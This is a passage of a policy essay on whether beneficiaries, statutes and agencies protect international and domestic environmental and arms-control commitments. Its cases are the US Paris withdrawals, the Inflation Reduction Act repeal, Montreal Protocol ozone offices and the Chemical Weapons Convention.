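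Trump had also begun to attack the states' own laws. In 2024, New York and Vermont passed "climate superfund" acts to make fossil fuel companies pay for damage linked to their past emissions. New York meant to collect $75 billion over 25 years. WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued both states after Trump told the attorney general to act against states that might be overreaching on energy. The administration has also sued to stop Hawaii, Michigan and Minnesota from seeking damages from oil companies, according to Inside Climate News' *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York's Climate Change Superfund Law*.

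Twenty-two states and several industry associations won their own case against New York over its climate superfund law on 31 August 2026. The main ground was that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the state law, as Sidley's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) explains. The judge held that this was so even though the EPA had by then repealed its endangerment finding on greenhouse gases, according to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026). She also held that New York could not charge foreign producers, because foreign relations are mainly a federal matter. If higher courts agree with her, the federal government can stop regulating these emissions and still prevent states from charging companies for them.

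Other cases were still open in the autumn of 2026. A judge had heard the challenges to Vermont's act in March but had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. On 5 October the Supreme Court heard a case in which Boulder, Colorado, accuses oil companies of misleading the public about climate change. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the outcome, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

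California's car rules were vulnerable for a different reason. Federal law lets the state set stricter pollution limits than the national ones only with a waiver, and Congress revoked several of its waivers in 2025. The Justice Department sued in March 2026 to end the state's limits on carbon dioxide from exhausts, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Sues California Over Car Emissions Rules* (2026) reports.

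California's carbon market has done better. Carbon Pulse's *Climate superfund suits potential “roadmap” for DOJ challenge to California ETS* (2026) reports that one legal expert thought the superfund cases might show the administration how to attack the market, but others doubted such a case would succeed. In September 2026 Newsom announced progress towards linking the market with Washington State's. California's market covers emissions within the state, whereas New York wanted money for emissions worldwide. States are probably safest when they regulate factories and power stations inside their own borders.

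### A delegation without a seat

For the second year running, the federal government sent nobody to the UN climate summit, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, describe the Americans who did attend: a group of 120 mayors, governors, business leaders and other officials led by Gina McCarthy, Biden's former climate adviser, and about 19 Democratic members of the House. Newsom met Brazil's president and signed a partnership with Portugal, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026). The Democrats had just won control of Congress, and Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reports that the visitors promised a return to the Paris Agreement "with humility".

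The unofficial Americans could reassure people, but they had no vote and could not offer any of the federal money for poorer countries that Trump had stopped. The Marshall Islands' environment minister said that state and local decisions could make a major difference, but that his country looked to the United States for leadership. Other governments were retreating too. Canada had dropped its consumer carbon charge and a planned cap on oil and gas emissions, and the European Union had softened its targets for phasing out petrol cars. Nepal's finance minister thought the American withdrawal had encouraged such retreats. Some probably had more to do with domestic politics, but the unofficial Americans did not prevent them. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, said no delegation was better than one from the Trump administration, which had promoted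 coal at an earlier summit.

### Did the coalitions protect the agreement?

There is little sign that the coalitions made the agreement harder to leave. They formed after Trump first announced the withdrawal, so they couldn't have deterred that announcement. They then had 29 months to change his mind before he could give formal notice, but he gave it at the first opportunity. By 2025, governors representing more than half the US economy had publicly opposed leaving, yet he ordered the second exit within hours of taking office. In terms of Dai's model, the coalitions had plenty of information but hardly any electoral leverage over Trump. Almost all the member governors are Democrats (Vermont's Phil Scott is an exception), and most of their supporters would not have voted for him anyway.

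The coalitions did somewhat more to soften the effects of the exit. Member states kept their renewable energy requirements and carbon markets after both withdrawals, and these laws affected emissions more than membership of an agreement with no penalties did. But they covered only about half of the country's emissions, and they were no replacement for federal policy. When Congress passed a large package of clean-energy subsidies in 2022, forecasters expected it to bring emissions in 2030 to about 40 percent below the 2005 level, compared with 30 percent without it. Congress has since repealed most of those subsidies. In October 2026, AP's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reported that the United Nations had raised its projection of warming this century, largely because of the American retreat.

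Companies seem to have done the least to cushion the withdrawal. Signing a declaration had required almost nothing of them, and few had built anything whose value depended on Paris membership. Phenomenal World's *The Anti-Climate Common Sense* (2025), written by an employee of the BlueGreen Alliance, a group of unions and environmental organisations, argues that many business leaders have kept quiet because they fear the president. It adds that technology companies, once among the keenest supporters of climate action, have been buying more fossil-fuelled electricity to run AI and want to stay on good terms with the White House. It also predicted that the loss of federal subsidies would increase the pressure on states to retreat from their own climate goals. Governors in the U.S. Climate Alliance now talk a good deal about household energy bills, as the group's *Alliance Governors Spotlight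 Action to Slash Climate Pollution, Energy Costs* (2026) shows, perhaps because that argument appeals to voters who don't care about the Paris Agreement.

It's harder to judge whether the coalitions made it easier for the United States to rejoin in 2021. Biden had promised to rejoin, and doing so took only his signature and a 30-day wait. The coalitions may have helped more with setting the new emissions target. In April 2021 his administration promised to cut emissions by 50 to 52 percent by 2030, slightly more than the 49 percent that the America's Pledge researchers had thought possible if federal and state governments acted together. This doesn't prove that officials relied on the forecast, but they had a published plan that built on existing state laws, and writing one from scratch would have taken longer.

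The coalitions also give experienced people a role between administrations that support the agreement. McCarthy went from Biden's White House to leading the unofficial delegation, and she and her colleagues will still know the foreign negotiators if a Democrat wins in 2028. The coalitions do not make a return to the agreement likely if a Republican wins.

### Supporters who came before the agreement

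The Paris Agreement did not create most of these defenders. In 2005, ten years before the agreement, 141 American mayors promised to meet the Kyoto Protocol's emission targets, even though the federal government had abandoned the protocol. California's Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, set targets for his state in the same year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Four Innovations Driving Climate Progress in State Government*. The link with Quebec also predates the agreement. The Paris Agreement supplied a common target and an annual summit, and Trump's withdrawal gave governors who already wanted to cut emissions a reason to organise. Few of them had ever opposed climate policy, unlike the chemical companies that the ozone treaty won over.

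Party affiliation explains much more. Nearly as many states sued to overturn New York's climate law as have governors in the Alliance. The partisan division was once less rigid, as the targets set by Schwarzenegger, a Republican, show. Trump's withdrawal may have hardened it by turning support for the agreement into a way of opposing him. That would have made it easier for the coalitions to recruit Democrats and easier for Republicans to ignore them.

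Four of the five states that produced the most renewable electricity in 2024 were Republican. They had wind farms, solar companies and workers with a great deal to lose from a change in federal policy, and the states' representatives in Washington belonged to the party in power. But the companies stood to lose a tax credit, which leaving the Paris Agreement did not take away.

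## Why did the beneficiaries of US clean-energy law fail to save it?

The tax credits were part of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which created or expanded 20 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act was the United States' main law for meeting its Paris target. The country was likely to miss that target even with the law and had no realistic chance of meeting it without the law, so the partial repeal in July 2025 probably weakened the American pledge more than withdrawal from the Paris Agreement did.

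A company building a wind or solar farm could choose between two credits. One returned 30 percent of the construction cost, or 40 percent in some areas that depended on fossil fuels. The other paid 2.75 cents for each kilowatt-hour generated in the first ten years (Balkir 2026, *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*). A wind farm that generates 700 million kilowatt-hours a year would earn about $19 million a year. Factories received a credit for making batteries, solar panels and other parts, and households received credits for electric cars and home improvements.

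President Biden's advisers expected this money to protect the law. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) had argued in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* that subsidies for green industry build support for later limits on carbon. Bharat Ramamurti, one of Biden's economic advisers, said the White House had wanted "the maximum political constituency" and had designed the law so that much of the investment would go to Republican areas. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts. Figures in The New Republic's *The Quick and Shameful Death of Biden’s Biggest Policy* put the investment share at about 77 percent, with companies having announced $642 billion in Republican districts and $187 billion in Democratic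 ones by May 2025.

### The prediction and the vote

In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the election, Biden said it would be "politically costly and economically unsound" to undo these investments. He expected senators from Republican states to oppose this (Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*).

Two Oxford researchers made a more specific forecast the next month. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might resist a large-scale repeal. Fourteen had signed a letter in August 2024 asking their leaders to keep some of the credits. The researchers chose the other 18 by scoring members on clean-energy investment in their districts, the closeness of their elections and their environmental voting records. Republicans held the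 House by only a few seats, so a few defectors could have stopped a bill. But the researchers warned that party leaders might pressure even the letter's signers into voting for repeal.

Close elections and environmental votes mattered so much that some of the 32 were on the list despite having hardly any investment in their districts to protect. Brian Fitzpatrick's district in Pennsylvania had none in the researchers' data. Richard Hudson, whose North Carolina district had the most of any Republican's at $12.8 billion, was not on the list.

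At first the forecast looked good. On 9 March 2025, twenty-one House Republicans (2025), 18 of whom were on the Oxford list, wrote to the chairman of the tax-writing committee in support of "sector-wide energy tax credits". They asked that any changes be "targeted and pragmatic", but did not mention the Inflation Reduction Act by name or threaten to vote against a bill. One signer, Buddy Carter of Georgia, had a $7.6 billion Hyundai car and battery plant in his district, but told Brugger (2025), in *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*, "For me, it's not a red line."

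Their opponents outnumbered them and demanded more. On 1 May, thirty-eight House Republicans (2025) wrote to the same chairman calling for full repeal and complaining that "parochial interests" were undermining the president. Three of the signatories were on the Oxford list. Four came from the 25 Republican districts with the most clean-energy investment, while only two members from those districts had signed the March letter. S&P Global's *Thirteen US House Republicans seek 'thoughtful' phaseout to clean energy tax credits* (2025) reports that two weeks later, 13 Republicans asked only for a slower phase-out.

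The credits were one part of a huge bill on taxes and spending. The House passed the first version in May by 215 votes to 214 (Jansen, *Which House Republicans voted against Trump tax bill?*) and the final version on 3 July by 218 to 214. Only two Republicans voted against the final version, and neither seems to have done so to save the credits. Thomas Massie of Kentucky had signed the letter demanding full repeal, and Fitzpatrick objected to the Senate's changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). If two more Republicans had voted no, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed, but none of the other 31 people on the Oxford list did so.

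### Which credits survived

Congress treated the credits unevenly, as shown in Olorunnipa's report and in summaries by the accounting firm EY (2025), the legal website Mondaq and Senator Shaheen's office (*Summary of Select Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill*). The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) covers the electric vehicle credits.

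| Tax credit | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Congress repealed all three credits |
| Home efficiency improvements | Ended in December 2025 instead of 2032 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects that start construction by mid-2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| Clean hydrogen | Only for projects that start construction before 2028 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Several more years before a phase-out |
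| Factories making clean-energy parts | Mostly kept, but wind parts lose it after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Kept to its original end date, with a higher payment for some uses |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept to its original end date |
| Clean fuels, including biofuels | Kept, with changes |

The credits that did best tended to have defenders whom Republicans already regarded as allies. Midwestern members, who had fought for ethanol credits in 2023, wanted to protect fuel made from crops. One colleague told Brugger that some of them had "red lines" in 2025 that they kept private. Republicans also supported nuclear power. Congress even extended the factory credit to coal for steelmaking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45X Advanced Manufacturing Production Credit* (2026), this coal is the only product under that credit that may come from abroad, so protecting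 American jobs can't have been the only reason for the change.

Local investment may have saved part of the law, though. Most of the factory credit survived, and it was the credit most closely tied to new plants in Republican districts. Some Republicans also worked privately to soften the bill, and hours before the Senate vote its sponsors dropped a proposed tax on certain wind and solar projects. But the new deadlines will leave solar panel factories with fewer customers, even with the subsidy. CSIS considers the result essentially a full repeal for wind and solar.

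### Whom did people credit?

Voters can reward a politician for a factory only if they notice it and connect it with something the politician did. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) tested both steps in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. They surveyed 5,026 American adults online in three rounds during 2024, asking whether there had been any new clean-energy investment in their community. In two of the rounds, they also asked how responsible the president, the governor and others were for such investment in the respondent's state. The researchers measured how far each person lived from the nearest new project and compared people within the same state, adjusting for party, income and other differences.

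About 27 percent of respondents said they had seen a new project. The fifth who lived closest to one were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely to have noticed it than the fifth who lived farthest away, but no more likely to hold Biden responsible. The surveys could rule out an effect on that opinion larger than about 7 points, but they could have missed a smaller one. Nationally, 41 percent thought Biden was responsible for the investments, 8 points fewer than named their governor.

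Public statements help explain this. The researchers collected what companies and politicians had said about 327 factory projects. Governors commented on more of them than the White House did, and Republican governors never gave Biden any credit. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials. In an interview published as Heatmap's *Transcript*, Gazmararian recalls asking a local politician in Weirton, West Virginia, who was responsible for the town's new battery plant. The politician laughed and named Baby Dog, the governor's pet, which attended ribbon-cuttings. The governor had a fair claim to some credit, since the state had offered its own incentives.

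The question about "your state" may have favoured governors, and the surveys did not follow the same people over time. People could also support the subsidies without crediting Biden. A Republican who thanks her governor for a battery plant might still object if Congress took away its subsidies.

Balkir found support of roughly this kind. Areas that had relied on fossil fuels qualified for larger wind and solar tax credits only if their unemployment was at or above the national average. After the law passed, support for making states use a minimum share of renewable power rose 5 percentage points more in the qualifying areas than in the others, and 10.5 points more among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party. Support for limits on carbon emissions did not change significantly, so people seem to have become more supportive of renewable energy itself. However, areas with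 higher unemployment may have differed in other ways, and the survey question was about state requirements rather than federal tax credits.

This goodwill won Democrats few votes. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared counties that gained clean-energy factories under Biden with similar counties that did not. They found no increase in votes for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024. *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, found an increase, but it also counted roads and semiconductor plants. Harris gained about 0.11 percentage points in a county with four projects, the typical number. That is 22 votes out of 20,000, a small enough gain to be consistent with the first finding.

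### Two Ford battery plants

Bergquist and Shepherd also interviewed people around two battery plants. Ford was building one in Calhoun County, Michigan, and the other, in Hardin County, Kentucky, was a joint venture between Ford and the Korean company SK On. The Michigan plant was expected to employ 1,700 people and the Kentucky plant 5,000, or one job for every 22 residents of Hardin County. Almost everyone they interviewed welcomed the jobs, but most credited state governments, which had helped pay for land and infrastructure, and thought the plants would go ahead whatever Congress did.

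Local leaders who had worked to attract the plants wanted state money for "this project" and showed little interest in clean-energy incentives generally. When asked about repeal, they said, "What we've got, the money we need, it's in place," and nobody expected layoffs. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers. Repeal may have been only part of the reason, since demand for electric cars was already slowing.

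Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the exception. They knew the law had helped their members, whose numbers had grown with the projects. But one leader had trouble persuading his members that Trump would reverse policies that benefited them. Construction jobs are also temporary, so these workers tend to be loyal to the union that finds them their next job and have less reason to fight for any one plant.

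Most of the future factory workers did not live near the plants yet. Fortune (2025) reports that production in Kentucky began in August 2025, about seven weeks after the House voted. Opponents of the plants already lived there. In Marshall, Michigan, three candidates ran against local officials who had supported the Ford project, and won easily in August 2024. In Kentucky, the state had bought the site two decades earlier and the nearest community had no elected government, so opponents had no local official to vote out.

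### Why did so few Republicans resist?

Few voters connected the projects with the law, so representatives had little public anger to fear. In a Yale survey reported by The New Republic, only 35 percent of voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about the law. By contrast, a public backlash helped stop Republicans from repealing the Affordable Care Act in 2017. But the politicians knew where the money came from. Carter had worked hard to promote the Hyundai plant and still voted for the bill.

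More time might have helped save the law. Shortly before the 2024 election, construction had not begun on many of the large factories announced in Michigan, according to Canary Media's *Michigan bets on EVs to revive its economy*. The *Financial Times* found that companies had delayed or paused 40 percent of the major factory investments announced in the law's first year. As in the Norland example, a company that has not yet built its plant has less reason to defend the law.

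Bergquist and Shepherd doubt that passing the law a year or so earlier would have changed much. Both states had been courting carmakers for decades, and Ford announced the Kentucky plant before the law existed. Wind power is an even better reason to doubt that a subsidy's age is enough to protect it. Its production credit dates from 1992, and Texas, a Republican state, generates more wind power than any other. Yet Congress gave wind farms an earlier deadline than battery projects, which had a much shorter history.

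Companies' narrow aims also weakened the defence. The signers of the March letter wanted to avoid "undoing current and future private sector investments", and Congress partly protected the current ones by letting developers still claim credits for wind farms already under construction. The deadlines mainly hurt developers of projects that had not started and the manufacturers that hoped to supply them. Meanwhile, solar manufacturers and installers were fighting each other over tariffs.

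Large companies had other interests to weigh. *The Decarbonization Bargain* (2024) places carmakers and heavy manufacturers at the centre of climate politics, between the green and fossil-fuel industries. Representative John James of Michigan, who had led efforts against electric-vehicle policies, said carmakers in his state had asked for "a reasonable glide path". The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, praised the law in 2022 and in 2025 applauded the bill that cut it.

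Party loyalty best explains the votes. Of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from the factory credit, 17 had Republican representatives, and all 17 voted for the bill. Cutting the credits helped pay for the bill's extension of the tax cuts from Trump's first term, so a Republican who opposed it to protect a factory would have been blocking most of the president's agenda. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to its effects on Medicaid and on energy projects in his state. Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced that he would not run again. Most of the Republican districts receiving heavy investment were safe seats, where a primary challenger is a greater threat to a member than a Democrat campaigning on lost jobs.

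The repeal may also make the next climate law harder to defend. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, Ted Fertik of the BlueGreen Alliance points out that carmakers invested tens of billions of dollars in electric vehicles and later wrote off much of that investment. He expects companies to be less willing to bet on a climate policy surviving a change of government.

### When local interests did change votes

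Two years earlier, some members of Congress had broken with their parties over clean energy. In 2023 the House voted on a measure to overturn Biden's pause on new tariffs on some solar panel imports. Most Republicans supported it and most Democrats opposed it, but 12 Democrats and 8 Republicans crossed over. In an analysis published by CSIS, the political scientist Nathan Mariano found that each solar factory in a district made a Democrat more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs. The presence of solar developers, who wanted cheap imports, had no clear effect. Twelve people is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the defectors' statements also stressed American solar manufacturing.

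Defection was easier in 2023 partly because the vote concerned a single measure, so members who broke with their party put nothing else at risk. The solar industry was divided and there was no obvious fossil-fuel position, so a member could side with a local company without seeming to join the other party. Tariffs on Chinese goods were also easier for Republicans to discuss than climate subsidies. Local factories seem to influence votes mostly when the parties' positions leave members room to dissent.

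Some states have passed much stricter climate laws, though clean-energy companies were not the main reason. For *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling interviewed 32 people involved in climate laws that Colorado, Illinois and New York passed after Democrats took full control of those states in the 2018 elections. Clean-energy companies lobbied mainly on clauses that affected them directly. Environmental groups did more to build support, and the bills passed because most electric utilities and industrial unions supported the bills or stayed neutral.

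Those groups usually got something in return. Colorado required utilities to plan for an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2030, and Xcel Energy, a utility, supported the law because the company would recover its costs. In Illinois, unions backed a law that subsidised struggling nuclear plants and set labour standards for renewable projects. Compromise also narrowed the Illinois law, which left out measures on heating buildings in part to avoid a fight with gas utilities. The state coalitions had an easier task, since they were passing new laws under friendly governments rather than defending an old law against a hostile one. But they had won over or neutralised powerful groups that might have blocked the laws, whereas the federal law gave money to many companies without securing their help in return.

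### Why refrigerant makers put up more of a fight

The manufacturers who sued over refrigerant deadlines in 2026 also failed to stop the government from acting, but they fought much harder. The refrigerant rules applied to every competitor, so a delay helped companies that had not converted take customers from those that had. Losing a tax credit also hurts a company, but its rivals usually lose the credit too. The refrigerant manufacturers could also defend their law without siding with the Democrats, because both parties had supported it and Trump had signed it, whereas no Republican had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act.

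The refrigerant rules cost the Treasury almost nothing, so weakening them could not pay for a tax cut. Because an agency had changed the rules, manufacturers could ask a court to review its reasons. Congress does not have to justify ending a tax credit to a court, so companies that had built factories relying on the credits had no comparable case.

The clean-energy credits were in a statute, like the cap on refrigerant supply that the EPA could not change. But because tax credits affect the budget, the Senate could cut them through a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in practice. Repealing the refrigerant cap would probably take 60. Democrats used the budget procedure to pass the credits in 2022 without any Republican votes, and Republicans used it to cut them in 2025.

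## What do laws and agencies add that beneficiaries cannot?

The refrigerant makers had supported both the supply cap and the equipment deadlines, but in 2026 they kept the cap and lost the deadlines. Congress had set the cap in the AIM Act and left the deadlines to an agency. Laws and the agencies that carry them out can protect a rule in ways its beneficiaries can't on their own. Some of these protections work even when hardly anyone profits from the rule.

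A statute determines what happens if nobody acts. Suppose Norland has two legislative chambers and a president, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of approving any bill about the solvent ban. If the ban is permanent, repealing it requires all three to agree, so it has a seven in eight chance of surviving a repeal attempt. If it expires after ten years, renewing it requires all three to agree, so its chance of surviving is one in eight, even with the same factories and voters. The real gap is usually smaller because one party can win all three at the same election. If the chambers and the president always agreed, the ban's chance would be 50 percent either way.

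A statute may also let people sue even if they have no factory to protect. Norland's paint buyers were too scattered to lobby, and so are most people who breathe cleaner air, but a lawsuit needs only one claimant and a lawyer. An agency employs people to read draft exemptions and check what factories report, and their jobs depend on the rule. They are likely to notice a threat that scattered beneficiaries would miss. But because they work for the government, they have little power over a minister who wants the rule gone.

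### Ozone offices with foreign budgets

Most developing countries that joined the Montreal Protocol had no company like DuPont, which had a substitute to sell and lobbyists to defend the treaty. The treaty's Multilateral Fund paid these countries to set up national ozone offices, usually inside the environment ministry. The offices draft regulations, license imports, report the country's consumption and help companies apply for grants to convert their factories. Pakistan's office opened in 1996 and still exists, although its ministry has since changed its name (UNDP, 2025).

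The offices are cheap. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), written by the protocol's technical and economic panel, puts total spending on them at about $210 million since 1992 across some 146 countries, an average of roughly $42,000 per country per year. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund has approved about $4.5 billion for all purposes, so the offices account for about 5 percent. The minimum grant is now $60,000 a year, and the panel expects the offices to need $45 million between 2027 and 2029. A separate United Nations programme, which runs regional networks where ozone officers exchange information, will need another $39 million over the same period.

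This arrangement protects the offices from budget cuts, a common threat, because a finance minister would save very little by closing an office that foreigners pay for and would put the much larger conversion grants at risk. But the offices depend on donors, who could stop paying once the last chemical is under control.

TEAP credits the offices with continuity and a culture of compliance. The panel works for the treaty, so it isn't a neutral judge. The claim is also hard to test, because nearly every eligible country received an office, which leaves few countries without one for comparison.

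### The return of CFC-11 in eastern China

China had more ozone officials than almost any other country. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how, after joining the Montreal Protocol in 1991, China set up a leading group with members from 17 ministries and agencies. One office handled imports and exports, and another managed projects paid for by the Multilateral Fund, which gave more money to China than to any other country. The environment ministry issued production quotas and inspected the companies that held them. China reported that it had stopped making CFCs by 2010, the treaty's deadline for developing countries.

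In May 2018 American and European scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than it should. CFC-11 had been used mainly to blow insulating foam, and old foam still leaks it, so some emissions were expected. But emissions had risen since 2013, which suggested that somebody was making it again. Later measurements of polluted air reaching two stations in eastern Asia linked about half of the increase to eastern China. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American government's atmospheric science agency, gives these estimates:

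| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The world figures could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes in either direction, but the rise and fall are clear.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, found out who was using CFC-11 by buying samples from Chinese suppliers and having them tested. *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* reports that 18 companies in 10 provinces were using it. According to EIA, the next stage of the ozone treaty had made it profitable to break the previous one. China had begun to phase out HCFC-141b, the legal foaming agent, in 2013, just after stricter building standards came in. The price of HCFCs rose, and some foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11.

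The ozone offices missed this because they were watching the legal producers, which China had consolidated into about 50 companies that inspectors visited often. Foam makers were small and numerous, and they bought CFC-11 already blended into other liquids, so inspectors had to test the mixture to find it. Yang points out that regulators did not expect a banned chemical to return and lacked the equipment and suitable penalties to deal with it.

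China has no competitive national elections, so foam buyers and environmentalists could not punish the government as Dai's model describes. The pressure came from abroad. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Japan's delegate said it might be difficult to keep paying into the Fund if a recipient was still producing CFC-11. China's delegation first condemned the EIA report as "baseless accusations". By November it admitted that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak".

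Once the government decided to act, its existing offices could move quickly. Officials inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018. According to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which reproduces the government's own account, they fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, or about $200,000. In 2019 they inspected another 656, opened six testing laboratories and stationed teams at all 16 plants that produced the main raw material for CFC-11. They demolished three illegal factories. In 2024 the government increased the penalties.

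Ten producers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 set up a hotline and offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production. They held quotas for a legal product and could be hurt if the scandal continued, so this looks like a case of beneficiaries defending a treaty even without elections. But they may equally have been doing what the ministry wanted, since the government says the hotline was set up to help its investigation.

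The crackdown's role in the fall in emissions is less certain. Officials found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the illegal factories. EIA's Clare Perry told Cooling Post that such small plants could not account for the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of annual production estimated by the treaty's experts. Measurements of related chemicals also suggest that production in eastern China was falling during 2017 and 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the inspections began. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the world's extra emissions.

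China remained in the treaty throughout, and the text of its ban never changed. The ban became ineffective in one industry because the offices relied on companies to register themselves, and the government had to learn of the violations from outsiders. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to monitor the air in regions with few stations. More stations would make it possible to detect violations without relying on violators to report themselves.

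### The chemical industry and the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the production and possession of chemical weapons. It also requires countries to declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals and to let international inspectors visit them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, helped negotiators design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, even though inspections could expose the industry's trade secrets.

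The association's members supported the convention partly because few of them made weapons, and they did not want the public to link them with poison gas. The convention also required member countries to stop trading one group of chemicals with non-members three years after it took effect, and let them export another group to non-members only with a certificate stating how the buyer would use it. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. That was about 1 percent of the industry's exports at the time, but the inspections would cost most companies very little.

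The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. It is difficult to know how much the industry contributed, because the treaty's backers also included President Clinton, senior military officers and George H. W. Bush, whose administration had negotiated it. Still, the association's support made it hard for opponents to argue that inspections would ruin American business.

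Congress gave the government power to enter private factories in October 1998, when it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. The United States had joined the convention 18 months earlier and, until the act passed, could not meet one of its main obligations. Inspections of American chemical plants did not begin until 2000. The act also made it a federal crime for anyone to make or possess a chemical weapon, required companies to file declarations, and protected their confidential information.

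The same act weakened the treaty. It allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the country, though the convention allows neither exception. Other members could cite the American law when they wanted their own exceptions. A legislature can therefore change an international commitment when it passes the law to implement it, and those changes are as hard to repeal as the rest of the law.

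The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. The treaty only partly explains this, because Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of these weapons in 1985, well before the convention existed. No American administration has tried to withdraw from it. The chemical industry has little reason to want withdrawal, but hardly anyone else wants it either, so it is still unclear whether the convention's business supporters could stop a president determined to withdraw.

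### Weapons laboratories without test explosions

Nuclear weapons scientists had a much stronger reason to oppose an agreement than chemical companies did, because they relied on tests to check new designs and train designers. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and its weapons laboratories argued against several proposals to ban testing.

In 1992 Congress suspended nuclear testing and banned it permanently from the end of September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. The next year it told the Energy Department to find ways to keep old warheads reliable without testing. The resulting Stockpile Stewardship Program gave the laboratories supercomputers to simulate explosions, and machines to study how plutonium and other materials age and behave under extreme pressure. The government also built the National Ignition Facility, a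 laser complex in Livermore, California, for about $3.5 billion. In the late 1990s the whole programme cost roughly $4.5 billion a year.

President Clinton offered this money as part of a bargain. When he endorsed a complete ban on test explosions in 1995, he promised to maintain the laboratories and keep the Nevada test site ready. He also arranged for the laboratory directors to report every year on whether the weapons were still safe and reliable. These reports would give a director an official way to say that only a test could answer a question.

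The bargain secured less support than Clinton needed. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Approval required 67 votes, and only four Republicans voted in favour. A few days earlier, the directors had told senators that the programme was going well but that they could not guarantee it would always be a substitute for testing. Both sides quoted them. The directors had no reason to promise more, because their budgets depended on the moratorium and on continued worry about the warheads, neither of which required a treaty.

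By the start of 2026 the United States had nevertheless gone more than 33 years without a nuclear test explosion, following the central rule of a test ban treaty it had never joined. The laboratories probably helped, since they reported each year that no test was necessary, and a president who wanted one would have had to overrule them or find another reason. But the country had also tested so much already that it had less to learn from new tests than its rivals did, and resuming would have invited Russia and China to follow.

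The law no longer protects the moratorium. India's tests in May 1998 met Congress's condition for lifting the ban, so since then a president has been able to resume testing without a vote. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Brandon Williams, who runs the agency in charge of the laboratories, had told senators that April that he would not advise an explosive test. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of having secretly tested a weapon in 2020, which China denied.

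The laboratories' expertise has supported restraint so far, but it could also be used to resume testing. The programme that makes tests unnecessary also maintains the site and the skills needed to carry one out. The government has estimated that it would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented test, so a president could do it within a four-year term.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

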